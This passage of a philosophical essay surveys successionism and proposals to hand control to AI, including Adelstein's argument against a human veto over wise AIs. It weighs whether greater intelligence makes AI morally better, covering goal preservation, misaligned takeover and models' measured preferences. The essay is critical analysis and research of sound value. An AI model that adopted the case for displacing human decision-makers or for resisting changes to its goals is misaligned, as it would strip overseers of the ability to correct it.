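3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

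He concludes that either AI or humans augmented by AI will inevitably succeed us. So even if every step of his argument is right, our successors might be augmented humans.

Sutton calls the four steps "clear and sure to happen". If each were instead 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 66%. The first step describes the present, but the argument needs it to stay true for as long as anyone might want to stop superintelligence. Humans' dominance over other animals gives the last step some support, but among humans, the most intelligent are rarely in charge. A worldwide agreement that kept companies from building superintelligence for decades would be strong evidence against the argument, as would a long period in which people still gave orders to AIs far more intelligent than they were.

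Patel accepted all four steps and still resisted Sutton's attitude. The Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both great changes, he said, and a Russian who was tired of the tsar would have been wise to ask which kind was coming. Sutton himself had allowed that succession could have good or bad outcomes. If some succession is certain, people have more reason to care which one they get.

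In February 2026, Sutton summarized his attitude in *The future of AI* for an audience at the University of California, Los Angeles. He argued that if we view AI as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But people don't usually embrace things merely because they are inevitable; hospitals try to delay death, for example, even though everyone dies.

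People can expect AI to take over without approving of it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a big AI lab as saying that nobody can stop superintelligence now and that an AI will end up ruling everyone. He expects this as firmly as Sutton does, but he told Teslo, "It's not my preferred outcome".

Sutton has a separate reason for pride. He told Patel that the universe has passed through great stages, from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and that a fourth is beginning. Living things, he said, copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand AIs and can improve them deliberately, and the AIs will design others. This reason is closest to the view that intelligence is good in itself, and it would need defending even if nobody could prevent the transition.

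### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella would welcome only a worthy successor, which he defines as an intelligence so capable and wise that you would gladly prefer it, and not humanity, to decide the future of life. Vox reports that at the New York symposium he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. In his view, consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He thinks that if AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss and value that humans can't imagine, we should let it.

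He says a worthy successor must be conscious and must have what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing itself and to discover new forms of value. These requirements would rule out many possible AIs. A machine that felt nothing would fail the first, however intelligent it was, and a conscious machine that wanted paperclips forever would fail the second because it would discover no new forms of value. In January 2026, the journalist Wright interviewed him about the traits of a worthy successor and "succession scenarios to avoid" (*AI After Us*, Wright 2026).

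Some of the guests on Faggella's interview series set similar conditions. One is consciousness, as in the title of his conversation with the cosmologist Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Carlsmith, another guest, sees the successor as a wiser civilization that uses AI.

So Faggella's position is closest to the view that certain things are good in themselves, though he values consciousness and growth rather than bare intelligence. It isn't trust in intelligence, because he doesn't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will have the traits he wants. Anyone who stepped aside for a machine would need to know that it was conscious, and a mistake could be impossible to undo. But there is currently no agreed test for consciousness in anything other than humans and perhaps some animals.

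Samuel's more basic objection is that value is always value *to someone*, and that "we're valuable to us". Faggella could accept the first claim, since a conscious AI would also be someone. The second gives humans a reason to object to dying out, whatever an impartial observer would think of their replacements.

### Adelstein's conditional handoff

Matthew Adelstein, a blogger who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, is even more particular about which AIs should be in charge. Writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, he argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. The AIs he has in mind would think hard about ethics and change their priorities when they found good arguments. He prefers Faggella's "worthy successor" to what Faggella mockingly calls an "eternal hominid kingdom", but sets six conditions that AIs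 should meet first:

- **Alignment.** There is strong evidence that they aren't secretly scheming. They might behave well even when they have an important opportunity to misbehave, or researchers might examine their inner workings and find their motives there.
- **Philosophical aptitude.** They want to find moral truths and sometimes reach conclusions that people don't share. Professional philosophers could judge whether they surpass the best humans.
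- **No lock-in.** They remain willing to revise their values.
- **Coherence.** Their preferences are stable, and change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence.** They are clever enough for the decisions in question, and far cleverer than us before they take over most of them.
- **Testing.** They have made good decisions at lower stakes, such as running a company, and then spent a period advising humans on bigger ones.

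Adelstein believes much depends on this. He divides futures into three kinds. In an *optimal* world, someone has optimized everything according to the right values. In a *compromise* world, someone has optimized everything according to a bargain among reasonable moral views. An *unguided* world is more like ours, where nobody steers by any particular moral view. He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than 10% of the value of a compromise one, and so less than 1% of the value of an optimal one. He expects a successful handoff to produce an optimal world if moral realism is true and a compromise world if it isn't. Without a handoff, he expects an unguided world.

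His main reason for such steep drops is that moral theories differ enormously on what to do with a galaxy. Suppose its resources could support either a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each or a billion people with a welfare of 10 each. Under totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, the large population is worth 1,000 billion and the small one 10 billion, or 1% as much. Under a critical-level theory, an extra life is good only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 5, the small population is worth 1 billion × (10 − 5), or 5 billion, and the large one is worth 1,000 billion × (1 − 5), or *minus* 4,000 billion. So a civilization that tried its best but picked the wrong theory could lose nearly all the value it could have achieved, or do worse than nothing.

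He thinks an unguided world would do much worse than a compromise because hardly anyone in it would be trying. People who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and he expects people to ignore AI advice that is strange or demanding. For the same reason, he doesn't want humans to keep a veto over wise AIs. He compares such a veto to letting an amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

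The ratios are guesses, and the one between compromise and optimal worlds looks especially uncertain. Space is large, so different moral views might each get most of what they want in different parts of it. Adelstein himself proposes such a deal, in which humans keep the solar system and reflective AIs direct what happens far away.

His numbers seem to make almost any handoff attractive. If realism and antirealism are equally likely, a successful handoff is worth up to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. The unguided world is worth at most 0.01. If a failed handoff is worth 0, a handoff with only a 2% chance of success would be better than keeping humans in charge forever, since 0.02 × 0.55 is 0.011.

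But humans can also wait, test the AIs and hand over control later. If there is an even chance that humans would eventually manage a successful handoff, the human benchmark is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.28. A misaligned takeover that led to a future worth 0 would eliminate all of that expected value, because nobody could hand control to better AIs afterwards. So although Adelstein expects little value from a future that humans make on their own, he has a strong reason to fear a misaligned takeover, and says that giving such AIs control would be "extremely bad".

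He doesn't trust intelligence alone either. His interview with Forethought covered why smart AIs won't necessarily converge on good values. He hopes for virtuous AIs because developers can build them with moral aims in mind, whereas no such aims guided human evolution. A deep atheist could say the same, and would mostly disagree with him about whether tests can reveal an AI's real motives and whether AIs can become good at philosophy. He thinks it fairly likely that they can become good at philosophy.

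By late 2026 people were calling plans of this general kind "handoverism". Teslo uses the word for futures in which humans survive but entrust their direction to AI, and distinguishes it from successionism, which allows humans to die out. She asks how anyone could confirm that a godlike AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get to consent. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports her estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, lists senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI who reject it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz believes that they dislike the idea, but he doesn't think they have a better plan, other than not building superintelligence.

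### Comfort as an explanation

Kulveit's explanation for the spread of successionism doesn't depend on whether successionism is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, and they also want to think of themselves as good. People are saddened by the prospect of becoming obsolete and dread extinction. They also want to be on the winning side of history, and two centuries of progress have taught them that new technology usually makes life better. These thoughts conflict, and Kulveit argues that ideas which relieve the discomfort will spread, whatever their other merits. Successionism relieves it by letting people see themselves as heroes working for the winning side and toward a good future.

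On his account, such an ideology can arise without anyone deliberately inventing it, because people recombine existing ideas and repeat the combinations that soothe best. His examples of the existing ideas are Moravec's mind children, Verdon's physics and claims of inevitability.

Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but says that this explanation isn't an argument against it. The explanation could undermine the support that a view gets from having many intelligent believers. Suppose someone gives successionism a 20% chance of being right, and then learns that it is popular at AI companies. If it is three times as likely to become popular there if true as if false, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, and the probability rises to about 43%. If it is equally likely to become popular either way, because it is comforting, the probability stays at 20%. In both cases, any argument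 for successionism is just as good or bad as before.

Whether comfort drives the spread of successionism is an empirical question. Kulveit says the discomfort is strongest among people close to the development of advanced AI, so successionism should be most common among them. But it could also be common there because people who already like the idea of AI successors are more likely to take jobs building them, or because those who build AI know things that outsiders don't. A better test would be to follow people over time and see whether their views change after they join an AI company.

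One commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that somebody could write much the same piece about AI safety. Fear also spreads, and believing that one is saving the world casts a person as a hero just as much. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about ideas of doom and had notes for an essay on them. If such explanations discredited a view, they would discredit both sides.

In his appendix, Kulveit addresses whether successionism is true and raises a more useful objection. He accuses successionists of defending a modest claim, that some form of succession might one day be desirable, and then acting as if they had established a much bolder one, that whatever succession happens by default will be good. Adelstein and Faggella defend versions of the modest claim, while Sutton comes closer to the bold one when he argues that we should embrace AI because it is inevitable.

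### A civilization that only does mathematics

Imagine that AIs have replaced humanity and spread across many galaxies. They are far more intelligent than any human, they aren't conscious, and they do nothing but mathematics. They prove deep theorems without end and cause no suffering.

A person who trusts intelligence should be surprised by this future. If minds become better as they become more intelligent, minds this brilliant should have found something worthier to do, such as creating happy lives, unless mathematics is the best use of a galaxy. Trust in intelligence is a prediction about minds, not a theory of value, so it can't settle whether mathematics is the best use. A hedonist who trusted intelligence would still score this future at 0, and should trust intelligence less after seeing it. Someone who instead concluded that the future must be good because such intelligent minds had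 chosen it would be treating intelligence as the standard of goodness rather than making a prediction about minds.

Someone who thinks intelligence is itself what is good could see the civilization as close to the best achievable future. Someone who values complexity might be less pleased. A short program can list every theorem that follows from a fixed set of axioms, so the civilization's complete library could have a lower Kolmogorov complexity than a page of random characters. Verdon's judgment would presumably depend on how much energy the mathematicians used. Faggella would call them unworthy because nobody in those galaxies experiences anything.

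People who see AIs as our children might tolerate these mathematicians, since children often take up pursuits their parents find dull. But parents usually put up with this for the child's sake, and the mathematicians have no experiences that could go well or badly. A successionist of this kind could still be proud of them, as people are proud of a family business that outlives its founders.

Someone who accepts replacement because it is inevitable has no basis for judging how good this future is. They would advise accepting it whether the galaxies were full of joyful people or torture chambers. To prefer one of these futures to the other, they would need a standard other than inevitability.

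## The argument that a smarter mind would be a better one

Someone who trusts intelligence needs an account of how it would lead a mind to the good. The usual account starts from moral realism. With its unstated steps filled in, it has five premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. Sufficiently intelligent minds discover them.
3. Discovering them changes what those minds want.
4. An AI with misaligned goals lets this change happen instead of protecting its goals.
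5. What the AI then pursues is good by standards we have reason to accept.

If all five are true, a misaligned AI will correct itself once it is intelligent enough. If any is false, the AI might still turn out well, but for some other reason, such as good training.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Häggström groups most of the argument's assumptions under the name "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires that moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels the agent to act on them. He is skeptical, but admits that if all three claims are true, most of his own case for fearing AI fails. He also remarks on how benign such a universe would be, since its laws would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter strives against the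 bad. A deep atheist who accepts the argument from priors will want strong evidence before believing that we live in such a universe.

The argument is compatible with orthogonality if its premises describe strong tendencies with occasional exceptions, because orthogonality is only a claim about which minds are possible. Such premises conflict only with the stronger claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to go with any motivation. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the two claims.

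### Moral truths, and convergence without them

Most specialists favor realism, as Dung's survey figures showed, and it fits how morality feels. Carlsmith, who leans against realism, says his deepest moral experiences seem more like perceiving something already there than like projecting his own attitudes. When people say slavery was wrong, they usually mean it was wrong even where everyone approved of it.

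An antirealist can explain the feeling as a product of evolution and upbringing, and can condemn slavery as firmly as a realist does. Häggström quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who complained that realism often amounts to thumping the table and adding "it is true that" to a moral claim. Blackburn was as certain as any realist that nobody should stomp on babies. Realists can reply that this certainty is evidence for their view, because we are surer that stomping on babies is wrong than we are of any theory that makes its wrongness depend on our attitudes. Greater intelligence might not settle this old dispute.

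Antirealists can also keep part of the optimistic prediction. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that readers who find realism confused should instead ask whether humans, aliens and AIs, starting from very different places, would reach the same moral views in the right conditions, and whether we would endorse those views.

In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Sekatskaya (2026) describes how intelligent agents might arrive at similar moral rules even if there are no moral truths. Sharks and dolphins evolved streamlined bodies separately because both had to move through water. Similarly, a social species that allows its members to kill one another is likely to die out, so any group of intelligent agents that need each other may settle on rules against such killing.

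But Sekatskaya expects this to produce agreement between humans and AIs only while cooperation benefits both. After a takeover, AIs might still need one another but no longer need us. Humans have strong rules against killing each other but still breed other animals for slaughter. Norms that evolve to support cooperation could likewise make AIs fair to their partners without making them kind to anyone else.

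### How a mind could find moral truth

Carlsmith poses a dilemma for realists who think moral truths lie outside the natural world. Either these truths affect what happens in our minds or they don't.

If moral truths didn't influence the evolution and culture that gave us our moral intuitions, it would be pure luck if those intuitions were right. We would then have no better claim to moral knowledge than an AI that maximizes paperclips. Extra intelligence wouldn't help much, since a mind that starts from mistaken intuitions can make its beliefs simple and consistent and still be wrong.

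If realists hold instead that moral truths do reach us through reason, they should expect aliens and AIs to come to agree with us about morality once they are intelligent enough, just as they should agree with us about mathematics. The argument for trusting intelligence needs this agreement. But realists would then have to explain how something outside nature influences a brain or a computer, and persistent disagreement among very intelligent minds would count against their view.

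Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, offers a way to resist the dilemma in *Can AI do philosophy?* He points out that people know many things they can't check, such as that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution selected for a general ability to reason, which turned out to work even on questions like these that it never selected people to answer. If the same ability gives people some moral knowledge, an AI could have more of it.

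He thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is the comparison with humans. Another is that a world with superintelligence would have an enormous amount of thinking available for designing better methods. He also notes that philosophy needs few physical experiments, though this mainly shows that progress could be quick if it happens at all.

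One method comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, so that one might give more weight to intuitions and another to simple theories. They would then test each one on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics or forecasting, and put the moral questions to those that did best. Adelstein admits that this could fail, because good reasoning about checkable questions might not carry over to ethics, where reaching the right answer could depend on starting with the right intuitions.

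Adelstein's 60% is about what people could build if they tried, whereas the argument is that intelligence alone is enough. He is unsure whether general superintelligence would bring exceptional philosophical ability by default. He also considers whether a mind that has never felt pain could understand why pain is bad. He answers that AIs would probably pick up human intuitions from human writing, and that we could build conscious AIs if the work required consciousness. But we might not get the chance to build them if a misaligned AI had already taken over.

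### Knowing the good and wanting it

Many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. Philosophers disagree about what this shows. The strong version of *internalism* holds that a person who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. *Externalism* holds that a person can make this judgment without being motivated at all. In the survey that Dung cites, about 41% of specialists accepted or leaned toward internalism and about 45% toward externalism.

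The argument that knowledge changes desires goes back to Immanuel Kant. *What might superintelligences value?* contrasts him with David Hume, who thought that facts can show people how to get what they want but can't make a basic desire irrational. Kantians answer that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so rational beings should change what they want as they learn more, and their desires should eventually converge.

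The same essay suggests how this might happen to an AI. Knowledge helps with almost any goal, so a superintelligence would try to understand the universe thoroughly. It might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and the discovery might transform its desires. People can't rule this out until they understand the universe that well themselves, but that is a weak reason to expect it to happen.

Dung argues that internalism, which holds that moral judgment is necessarily linked to motivation, only seems to offer firmer support. He imagines a professor who writes excellent ethics papers and gives good advice but is unmoved by any of it. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that she *sincerely judges* that she ought to do what her papers recommend. She might be using the word "ought" only to report what other people call obligations.

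An AI could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. Internalists, who hold that a genuine moral judgment always brings some motivation to act on it, would conclude that the AI hadn't made one, but it would still have killed everyone. Internalism can't raise the chance that an intelligent AI ends up morally motivated, because it guarantees the link between judgment and motivation only by making it harder for anything to count as a judgment.

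Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that a moral judgment motivates people only if they are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh it. An AI might not meet these conditions. Even if it did, its moral motivation could be weak and its desire to make paperclips much stronger.

A Kantian can answer that a mind that sees a decisive reason to stop killing but continues is reasoning badly, and so isn't fully intelligent. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say that anyone who relies on moral insight without motivation must explain how a superintelligence could have one without the other. But Oxford University Press's essay, though sympathetic to Kant, concedes that a machine could be extremely efficient at satisfying its desires without reasoning in this sophisticated way. People fear an efficient machine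 with bad goals, whether or not a Kantian would call it rational.

### Whether an AI would guard its goals

Even if learning moral truths can change what an AI wants, the AI may try to prevent that change. Häggström imagines a paperclip maker that wonders whether it should switch to preserving ecosystems. It compares the two goals by the only standard it has, which is how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. It can reach this decision without feeling any attachment to the goal.

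Müller and Cannon think this picture mixes two kinds of intelligence. *Instrumental* intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. *General* intelligence, the kind humans have, includes the ability to step back and ask whether the goal is worth having. A chess program limited to the board is no danger to humanity, however well it plays. To become dangerous, it has to step back and realize, for example, that it could play better by using the world's electricity supply, or win by killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this would not also ask whether winning at chess matters. People do ask such questions, and sometimes change their lives as a result.

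Müller and Cannon also imagine a greatly improved Go program. Those who fear AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it would have the first thought and not the second.

Häggström replies that the program could consider either thought without accepting it. A more intelligent mind is *less* likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" means "helps me win at Go", the program will correctly conclude that nothing is more important than winning. If it means something moral, such as obeying the Ten Commandments, the program can agree that killing everyone would break them and do it anyway. He suspects that people revise their goals so often partly because they are unclear about what they want.

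The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI which switched goals for this reason had never had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal was something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. He concedes that this is a little circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a final goal that moral insight won't change, and the realist denies that.

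His answer shows what would make an AI open to correction. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish a person who wants to help the poor, and happens to think that is best, from a person who wants to do whatever is best. Only the second would change course if they learned that something else was better. An AI like the second person would welcome moral discoveries, but it would already have an excellent value, the desire to do what is best, and its developers may have had to give it that value.

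#### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges goal preservation on different grounds. An agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to take the means to any goal it still has. A medical student who no longer wants to be a doctor isn't irrational for neglecting anatomy. This fits a common account of rationality, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, on which someone who has an end but doesn't intend the necessary means can become coherent by either intending the means or dropping the end.

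So an AI could abandon its goal without making a mistake, but that doesn't mean it is likely to. If it has to decide today whether to let someone change its goals tomorrow, it will decide based on today's goals, and it will usually achieve those best by keeping them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even when an agent's desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality biases its choices toward preserving them.

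An AI sometimes has reason to change its goal, but these exceptions do little to support the realist. In one of Häggström's cases, a more powerful AI orders the paperclip maker to care about ecosystems, and offers in return to build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maker rewrites its goal because this gets it the most paperclips, not because of any moral insight.

Goal preservation also protects good values. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. Decent people would refuse it even for a reward, and she argues that an AI which truly identified with human-friendly values might likewise choose not to delete them. But an AI that cared only about paperclips would refuse a conscience pill for the same reason. The values an AI has when it becomes able to protect them therefore matter most.

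An AI with bad values might avoid studying ethics if it expected the subject to change it. But it couldn't always predict what would change it. For example, an AI that studied humans in order to manipulate them would read a great deal of moral argument in the process.

#### Minds without a single goal

The systems theorist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects orthogonality on evolutionary grounds. He argues that no real intelligence could work like a paperclip maker, which has one goal and knows what it is. Living things have to keep themselves alive, so they evolved quick ways to tell good from bad. An animal spits out a bitter berry, for example, before the poison can kill it. Values also direct attention, because a creature notices what might feed or hurt it and ignores most of the rest. In his account, knowledge and values therefore developed together.

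Heylighen thinks that an agent whose intelligence was separate from its values would never finish considering its options. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60 possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10^88, and the real world offers far more. He says large language models avoid this problem because they have learned from human writing which next steps are plausible, and that writing also carries human values. He claims that such a model, if asked to maximize paperclip production, would never propose using human flesh.

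The arithmetic shows that no mind can examine every possibility, but not that the shortcuts it uses must be moral. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining every sequence of moves, and they pursue a single goal. Evolved values needn't be kind either. The larvae of some wasps eat living caterpillars from the inside. Heylighen also makes a claim about where AI values come from, which experiments on current models can test. If he is right, training on human writing gives people some reason to expect decent AIs, but it doesn't follow that a more intelligent model trained on the same writing would be more decent.

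His account does weaken the case for goal preservation. An AI with many half-consistent values, like a person's, has no single standard for rejecting a change to them. It might revise its values as people do, and its final values could depend heavily on its initial ones. Häggström, following a suggestion from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's goals moving through a space of possible goals until they settle. Orthogonality lets them settle almost anywhere, while the Tall Order has them all settle in one place. There might instead be a few places where goals settle, some much better than others, and developers would have to start the AI near a good one.

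### If the moral truth is strange

Even an AI that found the moral truth and acted on it might do things that appall us, because a truth that is independent of human attitudes need not match what humans want. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that, if moral realism is true, the correct moral view would strike most people as very weird, even alien.

Häggström discusses Bostrom's example that the true morality might be hedonistic utilitarianism. A superintelligence that followed it would turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram and second. It would convert human brains too, because they produce pleasure inefficiently. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it. According to an essay from Oxford University Press, AIs designed to be friendly to humans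 might one day conclude that humans don't matter, and reluctantly set them aside.

A realist can say that this is no objection. Many slaveholders would have found our views about slavery bizarre, but the slaveholders were wrong. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, a universe of hedonium is close to the best achievable future, whatever we feel about it. Dung adds that if humanity's extinction were morally good, we probably should not resist it.

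This reply works only if the AI has got the answer right. We might not be able to tell a strange moral truth from a strange moral mistake. The AI could try to explain its reasoning, but MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this kind of task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. If we accepted its conclusion, it would then be mostly because we trusted how the AI reached it, so we would want to know how it had done on moral questions we can judge.

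Sparing humanity might also sacrifice very little value. Bostrom proposes leaving the Milky Way to humans and other animals and converting everything else, about a hundred billion galaxies, to produce pleasure. On a strictly hedonistic view, that gives up only about one part in a hundred billion of the available value. But an AI that was certain of hedonism would have no moral reason to give up even that much.

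### MacAskill and Moorhouse on convergence

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a broader version of the same hope, that most people with power, given advanced AI and reasonably good conditions, would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. They call this "widespread, accurate and motivational convergence" and think it is unlikely.

They begin with two reasons for optimism, one of which is that people already agree on a lot, such as the value of health and wealth. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while disagreeing about what to use them for. Someone who wants the most pleasure and someone who wants the most satisfied preferences both support curing malaria today. With far greater technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss and the second for something else entirely.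 People also haven't reflected on ethics very much yet, and their views may diverge as they reflect more, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close after ten meters but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

The other reason for thinking a smarter mind would be a better one is moral progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that history was bound to look like progress to us, because we judge it by the values it produced. They accept that some of the progress may be real, but much of it came when mistreated groups protested and organized. Chickens can't protest or organize, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

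They then argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not realism is true. If realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs, because there are moral facts to discover. But morality may require things people don't want to do. If internalism is correct, they may avoid learning a moral truth because believing it would move them to act against their own interests. If externalism is correct, they may learn it without changing how they act.

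People might not question their values even if they had superintelligent advisers. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, and few ask whether their own values are fundamentally mistaken. Similarly, most people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after centuries of reflection, they would spend the money on strangers.

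Under antirealism, the difficulty is reversed. MacAskill and Moorhouse concentrate on subjectivism, which bases morality on each person's own preferences. People are then more easily motivated to do what is right, because what is right for them depends on what they want. But agreement is much harder. If "better" means "what I prefer", people will disagree about what is better because their preferences differ. If it means "what I would prefer after ideal reflection", somebody has to say what ideal reflection involves, and a subjectivist who doubts that any morality is objectively correct has little reason to think there is an objectively correct way to reflect.

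People would reflect in different ways, and ethics has many "free parameters", choices that no shared method settles. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both become classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness. The two would still have to agree on what happiness is, which brains or computers produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had. Under antirealism, nothing in the experiences settles how valuable they are. Relying on shared human preferences to settle it would be "like two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack". Their methods of reflection add more free parameters, such as how much weight to give intuitions relative to simple theories.

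Suppose there are ten such questions, each with five defensible answers, and reflection spreads people evenly among the answers. The chance that two people agree on all ten is 1 in 5^10, or about 1 in 10 million. Even if they had a 90% chance of agreeing on each question, they would agree on all ten only about 35% of the time.

How much this matters depends on how much value each disagreement destroys. If each destroys 2% of a future's value, as undervaluing variety by a fifth did in the toy civilization, ten of them still leave about 82%. If each destroys 90%, a single one is a disaster. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the best futures are a narrow target, so their pessimism depends on how fragile value is, the same question that divides Grace and Yudkowsky.

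MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument also challenges the view that humans will converge with one another but not with AIs. They think shared human preferences are too weak to bring all humans to the same detailed view. If humans did converge, the cause would have to be something about the world itself, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of experience, and that should lead AIs and aliens toward the same view too.

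They put more hope in partial convergence. If even a small minority of people found the right view and cared about it, they could trade with the rest, just as a rich collector can buy most of the world's Julius Caesar coins from owners who would rather have the money. If AIs that all had the same misaligned goals took over, nobody with the right view would be left to trade.

### What the five premises add up to

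The conclusion is only as likely as all five premises being true together. The credences below are invented, and each is the probability of a premise given that those above it are true.

| Premise | Doubter | Undecided | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Intelligent minds discover them | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Discovery changes what they want | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
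| A misaligned AI lets this happen | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| We have reason to accept the result | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **All five** | **0.4%** | **5%** | **47%** |

The believer finds every premise very likely and still ends up just short of even odds.

Multiplying the probabilities is safe only because each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. Multiplying probabilities estimated separately for each premise could give the wrong result. In Dung's survey figures, for example, 65% of specialists favor realism and 41% favor internalism. From those percentages alone, the share holding both views could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. If the views were unrelated, it would be about 27%, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower.

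Other links between the premises raise the total. If discovering a moral truth immediately changes a mind's desires, an AI that happens to discover one has no time to protect its goals. An undecided person persuaded of this might raise their credence from 0.5 to 0.8 that a misaligned AI would let the change happen, which would raise the total from 5% to 8%. And someone who believes in moral truths that bind everyone already has a reason to accept what a morally perfect AI would do, however strange it seems.

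A misaligned AI could still have decent values for other reasons, so a low total doesn't make bad values almost certain. Suppose the undecided person gives any AI trained in a certain way a 10% chance of picking up decent values from its training. For an AI too limited to discover moral truths, the chance stays at 10%. For a superintelligence, it rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or about 15%. So this person trusts intelligence only slightly and still has good reason to fear a takeover.

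## What today's AI systems show about intelligence and values

To learn whether intelligence makes minds morally better, people have to look at actual minds, because invented credences can only show how the argument fits together. AI developers have recently built many minds that differ greatly in ability. Someone who trusts intelligence should expect the more capable ones to behave better, other things being equal, and to lose some of the bad habits that training gives them. A deep atheist expects a model's conduct to follow its training, and expects extra capability to make the model better at pursuing whatever goals it ends up with.

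Deep atheists needn't predict that today's models behave badly. Companies train models on human writing and then to be helpful and honest, which could produce decent conduct even if intelligence contributes nothing to it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), calls most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

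### More coherent and more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have stable preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 23 models, which had to choose one event from each. They showed each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

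They used the model's choices to estimate a utility for each event, a number for how much the model favors it. They treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is then Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If μ_x is 1, μ_y is 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will pick *x* about 84% of the time. The better the formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

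The formula worked better for models that scored higher on a broad multiple-choice exam. Those models' preferences were also less often circular, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options were circular. The more capable two models were, the more similar their preferences were.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' values grew alike largely because the models learned from much the same text, so the similarity may not show moral convergence. If thirty pupils give the same answer after reading the same textbook, their agreement is mostly evidence of what the textbook says. Coherent values also aren't necessarily good, since an AI that wanted only to make paperclips could be perfectly coherent.

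Some of the preferences were bad. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More encouragingly, more capable models tended to be more averse to gaining power by force, though there were exceptions. They were also more opposed to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This fits the worry that AIs will protect their goals, although rating a future badly is very different from trying to prevent it.

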